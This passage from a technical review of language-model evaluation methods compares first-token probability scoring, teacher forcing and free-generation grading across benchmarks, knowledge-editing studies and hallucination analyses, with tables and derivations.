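First-token scores can be higher than full-text scores, not only lower as in the 2024 studies. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares the two kinds of scoring on RedSage-Bench, a set of cybersecurity questions. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the evaluator ranked the choices by probability and 45.7% when it graded generated text, while Qwen3.6 went from 59.2% to 85.9%. Which model looks better therefore depends on the scoring method, and adding a fixed number of points can't correct an old probability score.

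*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) turns multiple-choice questions into statements, ranks the statements by the probability a model assigns them, and compares the rankings with the model's answers when asked directly. The results of the two methods diverge systematically with model size and with post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. A comparison between a small base model and a large assistant can therefore depend on the method, even when the questions are the same.

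Part of the gap comes from the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), models did much better when they generated answers than when they were scored by probability, but much worse when they had to give a final answer without reasoning first. In *Mind the Gap*, reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 63.93% to 70.11%, even though the final answer was still scored by letter probability.

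A text score that includes reasoning therefore differs from a first-token score both in how the answer is read and in how much computation the model has done to reach it. The two studies by Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the scoring method, because their MMLU prompts asked for only a single letter.

### When a sentence test and a generated pronoun disagree

Subramonian and colleagues made the comparison for blanks inside sentences, the format LAMA uses. One of their prompts gives Aamari's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs, describes Aamari as very stoic, and continues with "___ rarely showed any emotion". The fixed-sentence test described earlier selects a pronoun for the blank. In the generation-based test, the model continues the text before the blank, and a program checks the first pronoun in the continuation. This task has the same scoring problem as tests of stored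 facts, although its prompt supplies the answer.

Their derivation gives the exact probability that a sampled pronoun differs from the sentence test's choice, as well as the minimum. Let $q(p)$ be the probability of pronoun $p$ right after the context, and let $p^*$ be the pronoun the sentence test picks. If the model's next token is a pronoun of the right grammatical case, the probability of a difference is

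$$\delta = 1 - \frac{q(p^*)}{\sum_p q(p)}.$$

Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.5, "they" 0.3 and "she" 0.2, so $\delta$ is at least 0.5. If the rest of the sentence is twice as probable after "they" as after the others, the test picks "they", because 0.3 × 2 is more than 0.5. Then $\delta$ is 0.7, and greedy decoding always produces "he". Disagreement is therefore likely when no pronoun has a high probability, or when the rest of the fixed sentence favours a pronoun the model would rarely produce.

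The formula compares pronouns, while the tests score answers as right or wrong. If the sentence test picked the correct pronoun, sampling any other pronoun gives the opposite score, so $\delta$ is exactly the probability that the two tests disagree. If it picked a wrong pronoun, $\delta$ is only an upper limit on that probability, because the model may sample a different wrong pronoun and the tests would still agree.

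Across six models, the first-token and full-text verdicts conflicted on 20.2% of instances, and on 24.2% when the pronoun was "xe". Agreement of about 80% does not by itself show that the verdicts are related, because two unrelated tests that each return "correct" 90% of the time would agree on 82% of instances by chance. On the dataset that contains the Aamari sentence, the correlation between the two verdicts was close to zero for almost every model and pronoun.

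It was between 0.40 and 0.76 on another dataset, TANGO, where the researchers built the test sentences from text the model had generated. This fits their explanation that models would rarely write the fixed sentences themselves. However, the comparison makes the tests look somewhat better than they are, because both verdicts on TANGO come from the same piece of text.

The researchers also read 2,400 generations to check the automatic grading. The program missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text and sometimes counted pronouns that referred to someone else. It also counted a text with no pronouns as correct, and models often avoided pronouns by repeating the name. Some of the disagreement between the two tests may therefore come from errors in grading the text.

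### Facts without answer options

Factual tests first moved beyond single tokens by letting LAMA's blanks hold longer answers. X-FACTR (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) did this in 23 languages. The models it tested fill a fixed number of blanks, so the researchers tried different numbers of blanks and used the models' confidence to choose among the results. Petroni and colleagues had wanted to avoid extra settings of this kind.

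KAMEL (2022), by Kalo and Fichtel, moved to testing models that continue text. It covers 234 relations, accepts alternative names, and includes dates, numbers and questions with several correct answers. The models reached an F1 score of about 53% on LAMA but only about 18% on KAMEL. (F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives.) KAMEL also covers a much wider range of facts, so longer answers can't be the whole reason for the drop.

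TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) offers both kinds of scoring for the same 817 questions about common misconceptions. In generation mode, the model writes a sentence or two and a grader decides whether they are true. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and a separate score records whether the answer is informative. The multiple-choice mode compares the probabilities of prepared true and false answers, so the model cannot decline. A model that declines every question can therefore score perfectly on truthfulness in generation mode but poorly in multiple choice.

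The prepared answers also contain clues about which one is correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on a newer two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives 10%. A model that sees the question doesn't necessarily use these clues, but its multiple-choice score can't rule out that it does.

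Chandak and colleagues then compared multiple-choice results with the correctness of free answers to the same problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model was right in multiple choice but wrong in its free answer. The two versions differ in more than scoring, because the model sees the options only in multiple choice, and seeing them evidently makes these problems much easier.

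### Grading complete answers

Current factual benchmarks usually let the model answer freely and have another model grade the answer. One example is SimpleQA Verified (2025), 1,000 questions that Google researchers selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA and corrected. The grading model receives the question, the gold answer and the full response, and marks the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Seattle, Washington" can pass where the gold answer is "Seattle", and some numerical answers have an acceptable range. The main score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted, so a model gains little by guessing at everything or by answering only when its confidence is high.

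The older method, string matching, needs a list of every acceptable answer and wrongly rejects correct answers missing from it. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo et al., 2023) found that more than half of the answers string matching wrongly rejected meant the same as the gold answer. This problem affects language models more than older systems that copied answers from documents, because language models phrase answers in their own way.

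A judge model can recognise a paraphrase, but it needs to see the gold answer to judge reliably. In the MATH experiment by Chandak and colleagues, the large model DeepSeek v3 had an agreement with the true verdicts of 0.72 without the gold answer and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the gold answer. On two harder benchmarks, recent models that had the gold answer agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The method requires a question with one definite answer, and a wrong gold answer produces wrong verdicts however good the judge is. Incorrect labels were one reason for making SimpleQA Verified.

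Many evaluations also use a program that finds the final answer in a longer response. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three such programs to the same saved set of Qwen3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in the response gave 90.37% accuracy, looking for a number after a special marker gave 87.87%, and looking for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found systematic errors when language models extract the answers instead.

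Whole-answer grading also fails if the model reaches its token limit before it finishes answering. With a limit of 256 tokens, Verma's model scored 51.55%, and the limit cut off 59.2% of its responses. At 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. With its reasoning mode switched on and a total limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them for reasoning and wrote no answer. A low score under these conditions is almost no evidence of what the model could answer.

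*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) defends probability scoring by arguing that it requires no answer extraction, gives the same result on every run, and reduces the influence of option order. The third claim is doubtful for option letters, since shuffling the options changed the letter probabilities more than the text in most of the models in *Look at the Text*. The first two advantages are real, but they make the score repeatable, and a repeatable score can still differ from what users see.

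### What different scores say about knowledge

Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1% with the same weights, probably because prefilling removed a formatting problem. A low first-token score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. But paired scoring can't establish that the higher score is the right one. On MATH, for example, multiple-choice scores were high because the answer options helped. Llama2-7b-Chat's text score on MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject was zero because it refused every question, so that score doesn't show whether it could have answered them.

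*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests models on facts that have changed over time, using only those for which a model gives an outdated answer a higher probability than the newer one. With a date added before the question, a Llama model gave the newer answer the higher probability in 81% of cases but named it in only 1% of its free responses. For Qwen-7B, adding the date raised the share of cases in which the newer answer was more probable from 0% to 78%, while the share of free responses that named it fell from 21% to 15%.

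One reading, suggested by the title, is that these models have the newer fact but fail to produce it. Another is that the date only leads them to rank a more recent name above an older one, which requires much less knowledge than answering the question. The paired scores fit both readings. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to test the newer name against other plausible recent names or find out what happens to the answer inside the model.

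## Edited facts under teacher forcing and free generation

Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact in a trained model, such as which city the Space Needle is in, without retraining the whole model. Edited models are useful for comparing tests because the researcher knows which fact the edit inserted and what the model answered before. When an ordinary model gives a wrong answer, it's hard to tell whether the model lacks the fact or the test is bad.

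The editing method ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with CounterFact, rewrites the weights of one MLP. MEMIT spreads such changes over several layers. FT-M fine-tunes one layer on the new answer, and MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes. GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and add a component that takes over for questions about edited facts. Papers on these methods usually report success rates close to 100%.

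### From 96% to 38.5%

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits that score this well also correct a model's answers to ordinary questions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three common question-answering datasets. In their first experiment, they used six editing methods to insert the right answers to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, starting from the original model each time. After editing, the model answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, ranging from 61.1% with FT-M to 1.2% with GRACE.

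The new questions could simply have been harder. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the six methods on three models, using QAEdit and the two datasets that editing papers normally use, and scored every edit in both ways. (MEND doesn't work with one of the models, Llama-3-8b.) The averages were:

| Dataset | Customary editing evaluation | Question-answering evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
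| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

The scores fall on the old datasets too, so the way of testing accounts for most of the difference. The customary evaluation is easier in four respects:

1. **Prompt.** It repeats the question exactly as the editing method saw it, while the question-answering evaluation puts task instructions in front.
2. **Teacher forcing.** It supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer, while the other evaluation lets the model continue from its own.
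3. **Length.** It looks only at as many tokens as the target has. The other evaluation lets the model write until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end marker.
4. **Score.** It counts the share of matching tokens, while the other evaluation has a judge model mark the answer right or wrong.

### How teacher forcing hides an early error

An example from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, shows how this works. An edit is supposed to move Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose the edit has failed and the model still prefers "Illinois", and treat each word as one token. Teacher forcing then gives this result:

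| Position | Answer tokens the tester supplies | Model's top token | Target token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Illinois | Massachusetts |
| 2 | Massachusetts | Institute | Institute |
| 3 | Massachusetts Institute | of | of |
| 4 | Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology |

Three of the four tokens match, so the failed edit scores 75%. The tester replaced the model's only wrong token with "Massachusetts", and the rest of the name follows from that word whoever the question is about. Without that correction, the model would have written "Illinois Institute of Technology", the answer the edit was meant to remove.

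Free generation doesn't solve the problem if the tester still counts matching tokens, because the old answer has the same last three words and also scores 75%. If the model would have written "Harvard University" instead, the score would be zero under free generation but could still be 75% under teacher forcing. A judge model would reject both answers. First-token scoring would also reject both, since their first tokens are wrong, but it would miss an error in a later token.

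### The cost of each change

Yang and colleagues measured the four differences separately on Llama-3-8b, with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged as a sequence in which each row makes one more change to the customary evaluation:

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| With instructions in the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
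| And free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| And a judge model | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| And natural stopping | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The instructions lowered the scores of four methods by about six points each, but GRACE's score fell by 59 because it generalises poorly beyond the exact input it stored. Removing teacher forcing lowered the other four methods' scores by 8 to 25 points. With the bare question, the same change did not lower FT-M's score and lowered ROME's by less than two points. Teacher forcing therefore inflates scores most when something else has already made the model less certain of the answer. Using the judge model lowered scores by another 3 to 11 points.

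Natural stopping caused the largest drop in score for every method except GRACE, which already scored near zero. Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which still gives a reader the right answer. Another was asked when April Fools' Day ends and wrongly answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of the drop to 38.5% therefore comes from failure to stop, which is a real defect in a product but weak evidence that the edit didn't store the fact.

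Teacher forcing also hides this defect because the model never writes past the end of the target. Free generation and natural stopping together account for two thirds to four fifths of the total drop for every method except GRACE.

The gap can be larger after many edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b one after another, FT-M still scored 92.5% under the usual evaluation but 22.9% in question answering.

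Teacher forcing also inflates the scores of newer editing methods. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, AlphaEdit's score fell from 96.2% to 78.0% and UltraEdit's from 89.9% to 58.5%. Even the unedited model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing, compared with 18.1% without it.

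### More probable than the old answer

CounterFact's original test only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a strict generation test, in which the model writes up to 50 tokens that must include the new answer and never mention the old one. Across 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEND scored 51.5% on the probability test and 1.8% on the generation test. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, scored 68.8% and 0.4%.

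MEND's 51.5% probably reflects chance rather than partial success. Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a model whose probabilities had become noise would score about 50%. MEND's probability scores were also near 50% on reworded prompts (49.3%) and on facts that the edits should have left alone (50.1%). In experiments by Yang and colleagues, MEND scored zero after 1,000 successive edits to two other models, even with teacher forcing.

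The strict test has the opposite fault of rejecting some reasonable text. After an edit that changed the language people understand in Colombia from Spanish to English, one model wrote "English, but it's still a good idea to learn some basic Spanish phrases". This begins with the new answer but fails because it mentions Spanish. Such cases can't explain scores near zero, since MEMIT passed the same test on 90.9% of its edits.

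MEMIT's score also depended on the text before the prompt. Park and colleagues added a sentence with a word related to the old answer. For example, after an edit that changed Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, they put a remark about the iPhone before "Tim Cook, who works for". MEMIT's success rate fell to 72.7% with these sentences, and to 46.4% when the added sentence contained the old answer itself. A test on the bare prompt, with or without teacher forcing, doesn't measure this weakness.

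### Facts the edit should leave alone

Editing papers also report locality, which is how well a model keeps the facts that an edit was not meant to change. They often measure it with teacher forcing, and the tokens the tester supplies distort this measurement even more. Liu and colleagues gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from the ZsRE locality set, and a judge model found that only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. Teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. The score can hardly show whether an edit has damaged the model's facts when it differs by only three points between questions the unedited model answered correctly and those it didn't.

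They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the setting that protects other facts over a 10,000-fold range. Teacher-forced accuracy stayed between 39.4% and 43.4% for the edited models and was lower, at 38.5%, for the unedited model, which by definition has perfect locality. However, the edited model kept the original model's top-ranked next token on 82.6% of the questions with the strongest protection and on only 29.4% with the weakest.

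This comparison looks only at the first token after the question. Liu and colleagues chose that position because the model's input contains no part of an answer there, so a familiar phrase can't raise the score. They acknowledge that the comparison misses changes later in the text. Here, that one token was more informative than an average over the whole answer for detecting whether an edit had disturbed the model.

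### Models that reason before they answer

Teacher forcing skips the text a model would have written before its answer, which matters a lot for models that reason first. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies edits to reasoning models that also take images as input. One test pairs a photograph of the Central Library of UNAM, the Mexican university, with an edit that identifies the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts that answer's tokens almost perfectly. When it generates freely, it identifies the UNAM building in its reasoning, notes the conflict with the edit, and rejects the edit.

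Huang and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the answer matches the target and a judge model confirms that the reasoning relies on the edited fact. On the reasoning model Vision-R1, this score was 5.5 to 99 percentage points lower than the teacher-forced score, depending on the editing method and on whether the image contradicted the edit. On LLaVA-1.5, which answers without written reasoning, the gap was always under 23 points.

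Rejected edits explain only part of this. Fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains small additions to the weights) and WISE left Vision-R1 unable to produce its usual format of reasoning followed by an answer, so a low score may come from broken output rather than rejection. The clearest evidence of rejection comes from IKE, which changes no weights. It left the format intact in 85.5% of Vision-R1's outputs. On new photographs of the same subjects, IKE succeeded with Vision-R1 in 57.2% of cases when the image was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it wasn't. With LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 99.7% and 92.3%.

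An edited model that does not call the UNAM library in the photograph an Oxford college is correct, so the failed edit is arguably good for truthfulness. Regardless, the teacher-forced score of nearly 100% poorly predicts what the model will answer.

### When the two tests agree

Teacher forcing doesn't always mislead. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, reported their main results with teacher forcing and then checked them with free generation. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct and let the model write its own answers for 500 of them. An answer counted only if the text up to the first full stop or line break matched the target, apart from details such as capital letters and articles. KLOD is their own method, and LocFT-BF and OVERTONE are two other forms of fine-tuning:

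| Method | Edit prompt, teacher-forced | Edit prompt, free | Reworded, teacher-forced | Reworded, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 66.6% | 59.4% | 52.2% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 99.8% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| OVERTONE | 99.8% | 99.6% | 58.1% | 56.4% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 99.6% | 47.4% | 48.0% |

The three fine-tuning methods' scores barely change. AlphaEdit loses 14 points on the edit prompt, and on reworded prompts it drops from first place to third.

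The near-perfect scores had to hold up, at least as far as the answer tokens go, because greedy decoding from the same prompt reproduces any target whose tokens all rank first under teacher forcing. An answer of $n$ tokens with at least one error loses at least $1/n$ of its teacher-forced score. So if $A$ is the average teacher-forced score and no target has more than $n$ tokens, the share $F$ of targets that greedy decoding reproduces must satisfy

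$$1 - n(1 - A) \;\le\; F \;\le\; A.$$

Gu and colleagues note that edit targets typically have fewer than five tokens. With $n = 4$, KLOD's teacher-forced score of 99.7% guarantees that free generation reproduces at least 98.8% of the targets. AlphaEdit's 80.3% guarantees only 21%, because its errors could be spread over many answers rather than concentrated in a few. A teacher-forced score is therefore strong evidence about greedy decoding from the same prompt at 99.7%, but weak evidence at 80%.

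With one-token targets, $F$ equals $A$, because the tester has no earlier answer tokens to supply. CounterFact's targets are often single words such as "English" or "Philadelphia", which probably explains why the reworded scores also agree fairly well, even though they are near 50%. Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On Llama-3-8b, FT-M, ROME and MEMIT scored 88% to 92% on CounterFact in the question-answering evaluation, but only 56% to 69% on QAEdit, which has targets such as "Horacio Coppola". The datasets differ in other ways too, so answer length may not be the only reason for the gap.

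The bound assumes an unchanged prompt and doesn't cover what the model writes after the answer. Many of the edits in *The Mirage of Model Editing* failed when the prompt changed or when the model kept writing past the answer.

### The right text without a usable fact

Some edits pass a free-generation test but fail when the question takes another form. Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one, sometimes with a third option for uncertainty. The models chose the new answer much less often than you would expect from their scores on the usual tests. In one case, a model wrote the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked directly, but picked the old one, "New Gods", from the list.

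Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edited models with negated prompts. After an edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the models still completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed in this way on all four datasets. Editing with the negated sentence made little difference, since a model edited to say that her language is *not* English also completed the plain sentence with "English". These edits seem to have associated the subject's name with the target word, largely regardless of the sentence's meaning.

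A related problem arises when some newer methods insert a paragraph containing several facts and train the model on it with teacher forcing. In *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on such passages before any editing. Loss is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. It fell towards the end of the passage, although the facts there were just as new to the model. It also fell when they shuffled the sentences, so the later sentences weren't simply easier. The earlier text makes the later facts easier to guess, which weakens the training signal for storing them.

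After editing, the models could recite the passages but often couldn't answer questions about them. With FT-M, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reproduced 99.9% of the passage text in response to the original prompt, but gave the complete key phrase for only 16.1% of questions about single facts. For LoRA on Llama 3.1, the figures were 100% and 43.8%. The models generated the passages freely, so removing teacher forcing from the test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Each model's own correct earlier sentences helped it produce the later ones, just as text supplied by a tester would have.

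Recall was also worse for facts later in the passage, as this explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues then made the earlier text less useful during editing by randomly shifting the position information that the model attaches to it. This raised the LoRA figure from 43.8% to 56.8%, and word overlap with the correct answers improved in all 30 combinations of method, model and dataset. But the gains were about as large for the second to fourth questions as for later ones. If help from earlier text were the only cause, the later facts should have gained more, so there are probably other causes too.

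## Where wrong answers go wrong in the output distribution

Nobody knows in advance which facts an unedited model has stored, but a researcher can check how much probability the model gave the correct answer when it wrote a wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues did this in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* for 18 Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. They conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". Whether their results support this depends on how much the start of an answer reveals about the rest.

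Each model used greedy decoding to answer 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. The paper calls any wrong answer a hallucination. An answer counted as wrong if it failed a substring match against the dataset's accepted answers.

### Adding up the accepted first tokens

Yeom and colleagues call the position where the model starts its answer the commitment step, $t_c$. Their instruction-tuned models answer short questions immediately, so $t_c$ is the first token of the response. At that position they add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start the correct answer $c$:

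$$P_{\text{mass}}(t; c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t}),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $S_c$ the set of accepted first tokens. To build this set, they take the dataset's accepted answers, typically 5 to 20 per question, and write each one in six ways, varying the capital letters and the leading space. They keep the first token of every version, which usually leaves 12 to 20 different tokens. If this sum is at least 0.2 and the answer is still wrong, they call the error a commitment failure.

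The paper's main example is a question whose answer is St. Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The accepted first tokens have a combined probability of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". Because of this surface form competition at the first token, the most probable single token is "Mos", at 0.312, and greedy decoding starts a different answer.

If all of the 0.501 belonged to St. Basil's, a method that compared answers instead of tokens would get the question right. But "Saint" could also lead to Saint Petersburg, and "C" to the Cathedral of Christ the Saviour, which is also in Moscow. If "Mos" leads to only one answer, St. Basil's needs more than 62% of the 0.501 to beat it.

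Commitment failures made up 16% of all errors for the smallest instruction-tuned model in each family, 41% for Qwen2.5-72B and 47% for Llama-3.1-70B. These percentages use a threshold of 0.2. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share was 54% with a threshold of 0.1 and 37% with 0.4, but larger instruction-tuned models had higher shares at every threshold tested. The share rose partly because larger models made fewer errors overall. From the smallest Llama to the largest, commitment failures rose from 401 to 780, while total errors fell from 2,559 to 1,659.

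### Errors that start correctly

In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token was accepted, but the answer went wrong later. Yeom and colleagues call these multi-token divergences. The other 20%, which they call first-token selection failures, began with a token outside the accepted set, such as "Mos".

The counts in the paper also allow an estimate of how the same models would have done under first-token scoring:

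| Instruction-tuned model | Selection failures (share of all errors) | Divergences (share of all errors) | Whole-answer accuracy | Estimated first-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2.9% | 13.5% | 8.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.6% | 13.8% | 11.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.7% | 20.4% | 24.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.0% | 34.7% | 36.4% | 58.5% |
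| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.3% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 20.4% | 31.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 23.7% | 32.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.2% | 36.8% | 44.7% | 65.0% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimate adds 610 divergences to 1,341 correct answers and divides by 3,000. It assumes that every correct answer starts with an accepted token, so it may be slightly too high. For 1,288 of the correct answers, the accepted first tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2. If none of the other 53 started with an accepted token, the score would be 63.3%.

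The estimate also assumes that no error below the 0.2 threshold starts with an accepted token. Some probably do, because a token can rank first with a probability below 0.2, and each would raise the first-token score. So first-token scoring would give this model a score roughly 20 percentage points higher than scoring its whole answers would. For the smallest Qwen model, it would more than double the score.

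A stricter threshold wouldn't remove these cases. Qwen3.5-9B gave the accepted first tokens a combined probability of at least 0.8 on 840 questions and still got 31% of them wrong. Any wrong first token had a probability of at most 0.2 on these questions, so it could have been the most likely only if the accepted tokens had split their 0.8 at least five ways. Nearly all of these errors must therefore be divergences. The errors with the highest sums look most like failures to use a known fact, but they are the ones where the model most clearly started with an accepted token and went on to something else.

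### Whether the model knew the answer

In the paper's example of a divergence, a model answers "Adam Levine" when the correct answer is Adam Smith. The high probability of "Adam" is weak evidence that the model knew the answer, since a model that had never encountered Adam Smith could produce "Adam" just as easily.

The paper's mathematical appendix leads to the same conclusion. It assumes that the model has some probability $P(c)$ of being about to write answer $c$. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that it would then start with an accepted token, and let $\epsilon$ be the highest probability of starting with one of those tokens when it is about to write some other answer. Yeom and colleagues show that

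$$\gamma\, P(c) \;\le\; P_{\text{mass}} \;\le\; P(c) + (1 - P(c))\,\epsilon.$$

If no competing answer can start with an accepted token, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the sum never exceeds the probability of the correct answer. For Adam Smith, $\epsilon$ is 1, because a model about to write "Adam Levine" always starts with "Adam". The upper limit is then 1 regardless of $P(c)$, so a high sum doesn't show that the correct answer had any probability. Even an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 allows a sum of 0.2 when $P(c)$ is zero.

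Different gold answers in datasets like these often share a first token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* counted how many different gold answers start with each token in TriviaQA, NQ-Open and a third set of search questions. With Llama's tokenizer, only 24% of the first tokens counted belonged to a single gold answer, and 13% started more than 20. The count left out first tokens shorter than three characters, which are probably even less specific.

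The accepted set can also contain words that don't identify a particular answer. If a dataset accepts "The Beatles", the set for that question includes "The", so any response that opens with "The" contributes to the sum. Yeom and colleagues list "The" among the most probable first tokens for the two smallest instruction-tuned Qwen models they tested. They excluded all-capitals versions of each answer because these would add single capital letters to the sets of many unrelated answers.

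### Errors with a wrong first token

Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the sum cannot distinguish belief in an answer from a shared beginning. They therefore analyse first-token selection failures separately, because in those cases the model didn't write a shared token and then continue with another name. This restriction is sensible, but it leaves only 3% to 10% of all errors. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the unchosen tokens may still belong to other answers, as "Saint" might in the cathedral example.

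They compared 128 selection failures in Qwen3.5-9B with 840 correct answers for which the sum was also at least 0.2. The most probable accepted token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers, and the average was lower in the failures for all 18 models. In the abstract, they interpret this to mean that the correct answer has similar support in both groups, but that this support is spread across several forms in the failures.

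The appendix shows that in Qwen3.5-9B, the main difference between the failures and the correct answers is that the accepted tokens had much less total probability in the failures. Both groups had a minimum total of 0.2, but the average was about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers. In the median failure, one form had about 98% of the correct answer's probability, so there was little splitting between forms.

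Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers chose the groups. In a selection failure, a wrong token is by definition the most probable, so every accepted token must have a probability below 0.5, while in a correct answer the accepted token's probability can be higher.

Two ratios from the appendix show how unusual the cathedral example is. The first is the most probable accepted token's share of the total probability of all accepted tokens. It is 0.49 for St. Basil's, while the medians for the instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.76 to nearly 1. The second is the wrong token's probability divided by the same total. It is 0.62 for "Mos", while the medians for these models ranged from 1.13 to 1.65. So in more than half of their selection failures, the wrong token was more probable than all accepted tokens together, and no way of combining the correct forms could have changed the result.

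Yeom and colleagues tried combining forms by grouping equivalent tokens among the 50 most probable and picking the best group. This corrected 2.4% of selection failures (about four questions) in Llama-3.1-70B Instruct and 1.8% (about two) in Qwen2.5-72B Instruct. It corrected 5.7% and 6.7% in the base versions. The grouping may have missed pairs such as "Saint" and "St", but the ratios suggest that even a perfect grouping wouldn't correct most of the failures.

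Selection failures are still interesting because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.26 differs from one that gives it almost none. If all of that probability really belongs to the right answer, random sampling would produce it about once in four attempts. But "knowing" usually means more than this. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They look for questions that a model can consistently answer correctly but gets wrong with high certainty after a seemingly trivial change to the prompt. A model that consistently answers a question correctly has shown that it can produce the whole answer.

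### The second token

Wrong answers can diverge from the correct answer at different tokens. "Adam Lambert" diverges from "Adam Smith" at the second token. "George Washington Carver", the name of an agricultural scientist, matches the first US president's name for two tokens and diverges at the third. Yeom and colleagues sorted the divergences by whether the first two tokens matched the start of an accepted answer.

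In Llama-3.1-70B Instruct, 83% of divergences matched the correct answer for at least two tokens. Scoring the first two tokens would lower this model's estimated accuracy only slightly, from 65% to about 62%, still far above its whole-answer accuracy of 44.7%. For Qwen3.5-0.8B Instruct, only 44% of divergences matched for two tokens, and scoring the second token would lower the estimate from 21% to 14%. A second token helps much less with the large model because its wrong answers match the correct answers for more tokens.

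The researchers also measured the entropy of the second token's distribution, which approaches zero as one token becomes nearly certain and is roughly 0.05 when one token has a 99% probability. In Llama-3.1-70B Instruct, it averaged 0.10 when the second token matched an accepted answer and 0.59 when it didn't. In Qwen2.5-72B Instruct, the averages were 0.05 and 0.43. Entropy was higher for non-matching tokens in every model with enough cases to compare.

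Low entropy at the second token means that "Washington" was nearly certain after "George". Yeom and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model had already committed to a specific phrase at the first token, but the measurement doesn't show this. The wrong answer separates from the right one at "Carver" or later, and they report no entropy for that position. A model could be certain of "New York" and still have several ways to continue.

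### Correct answers marked wrong

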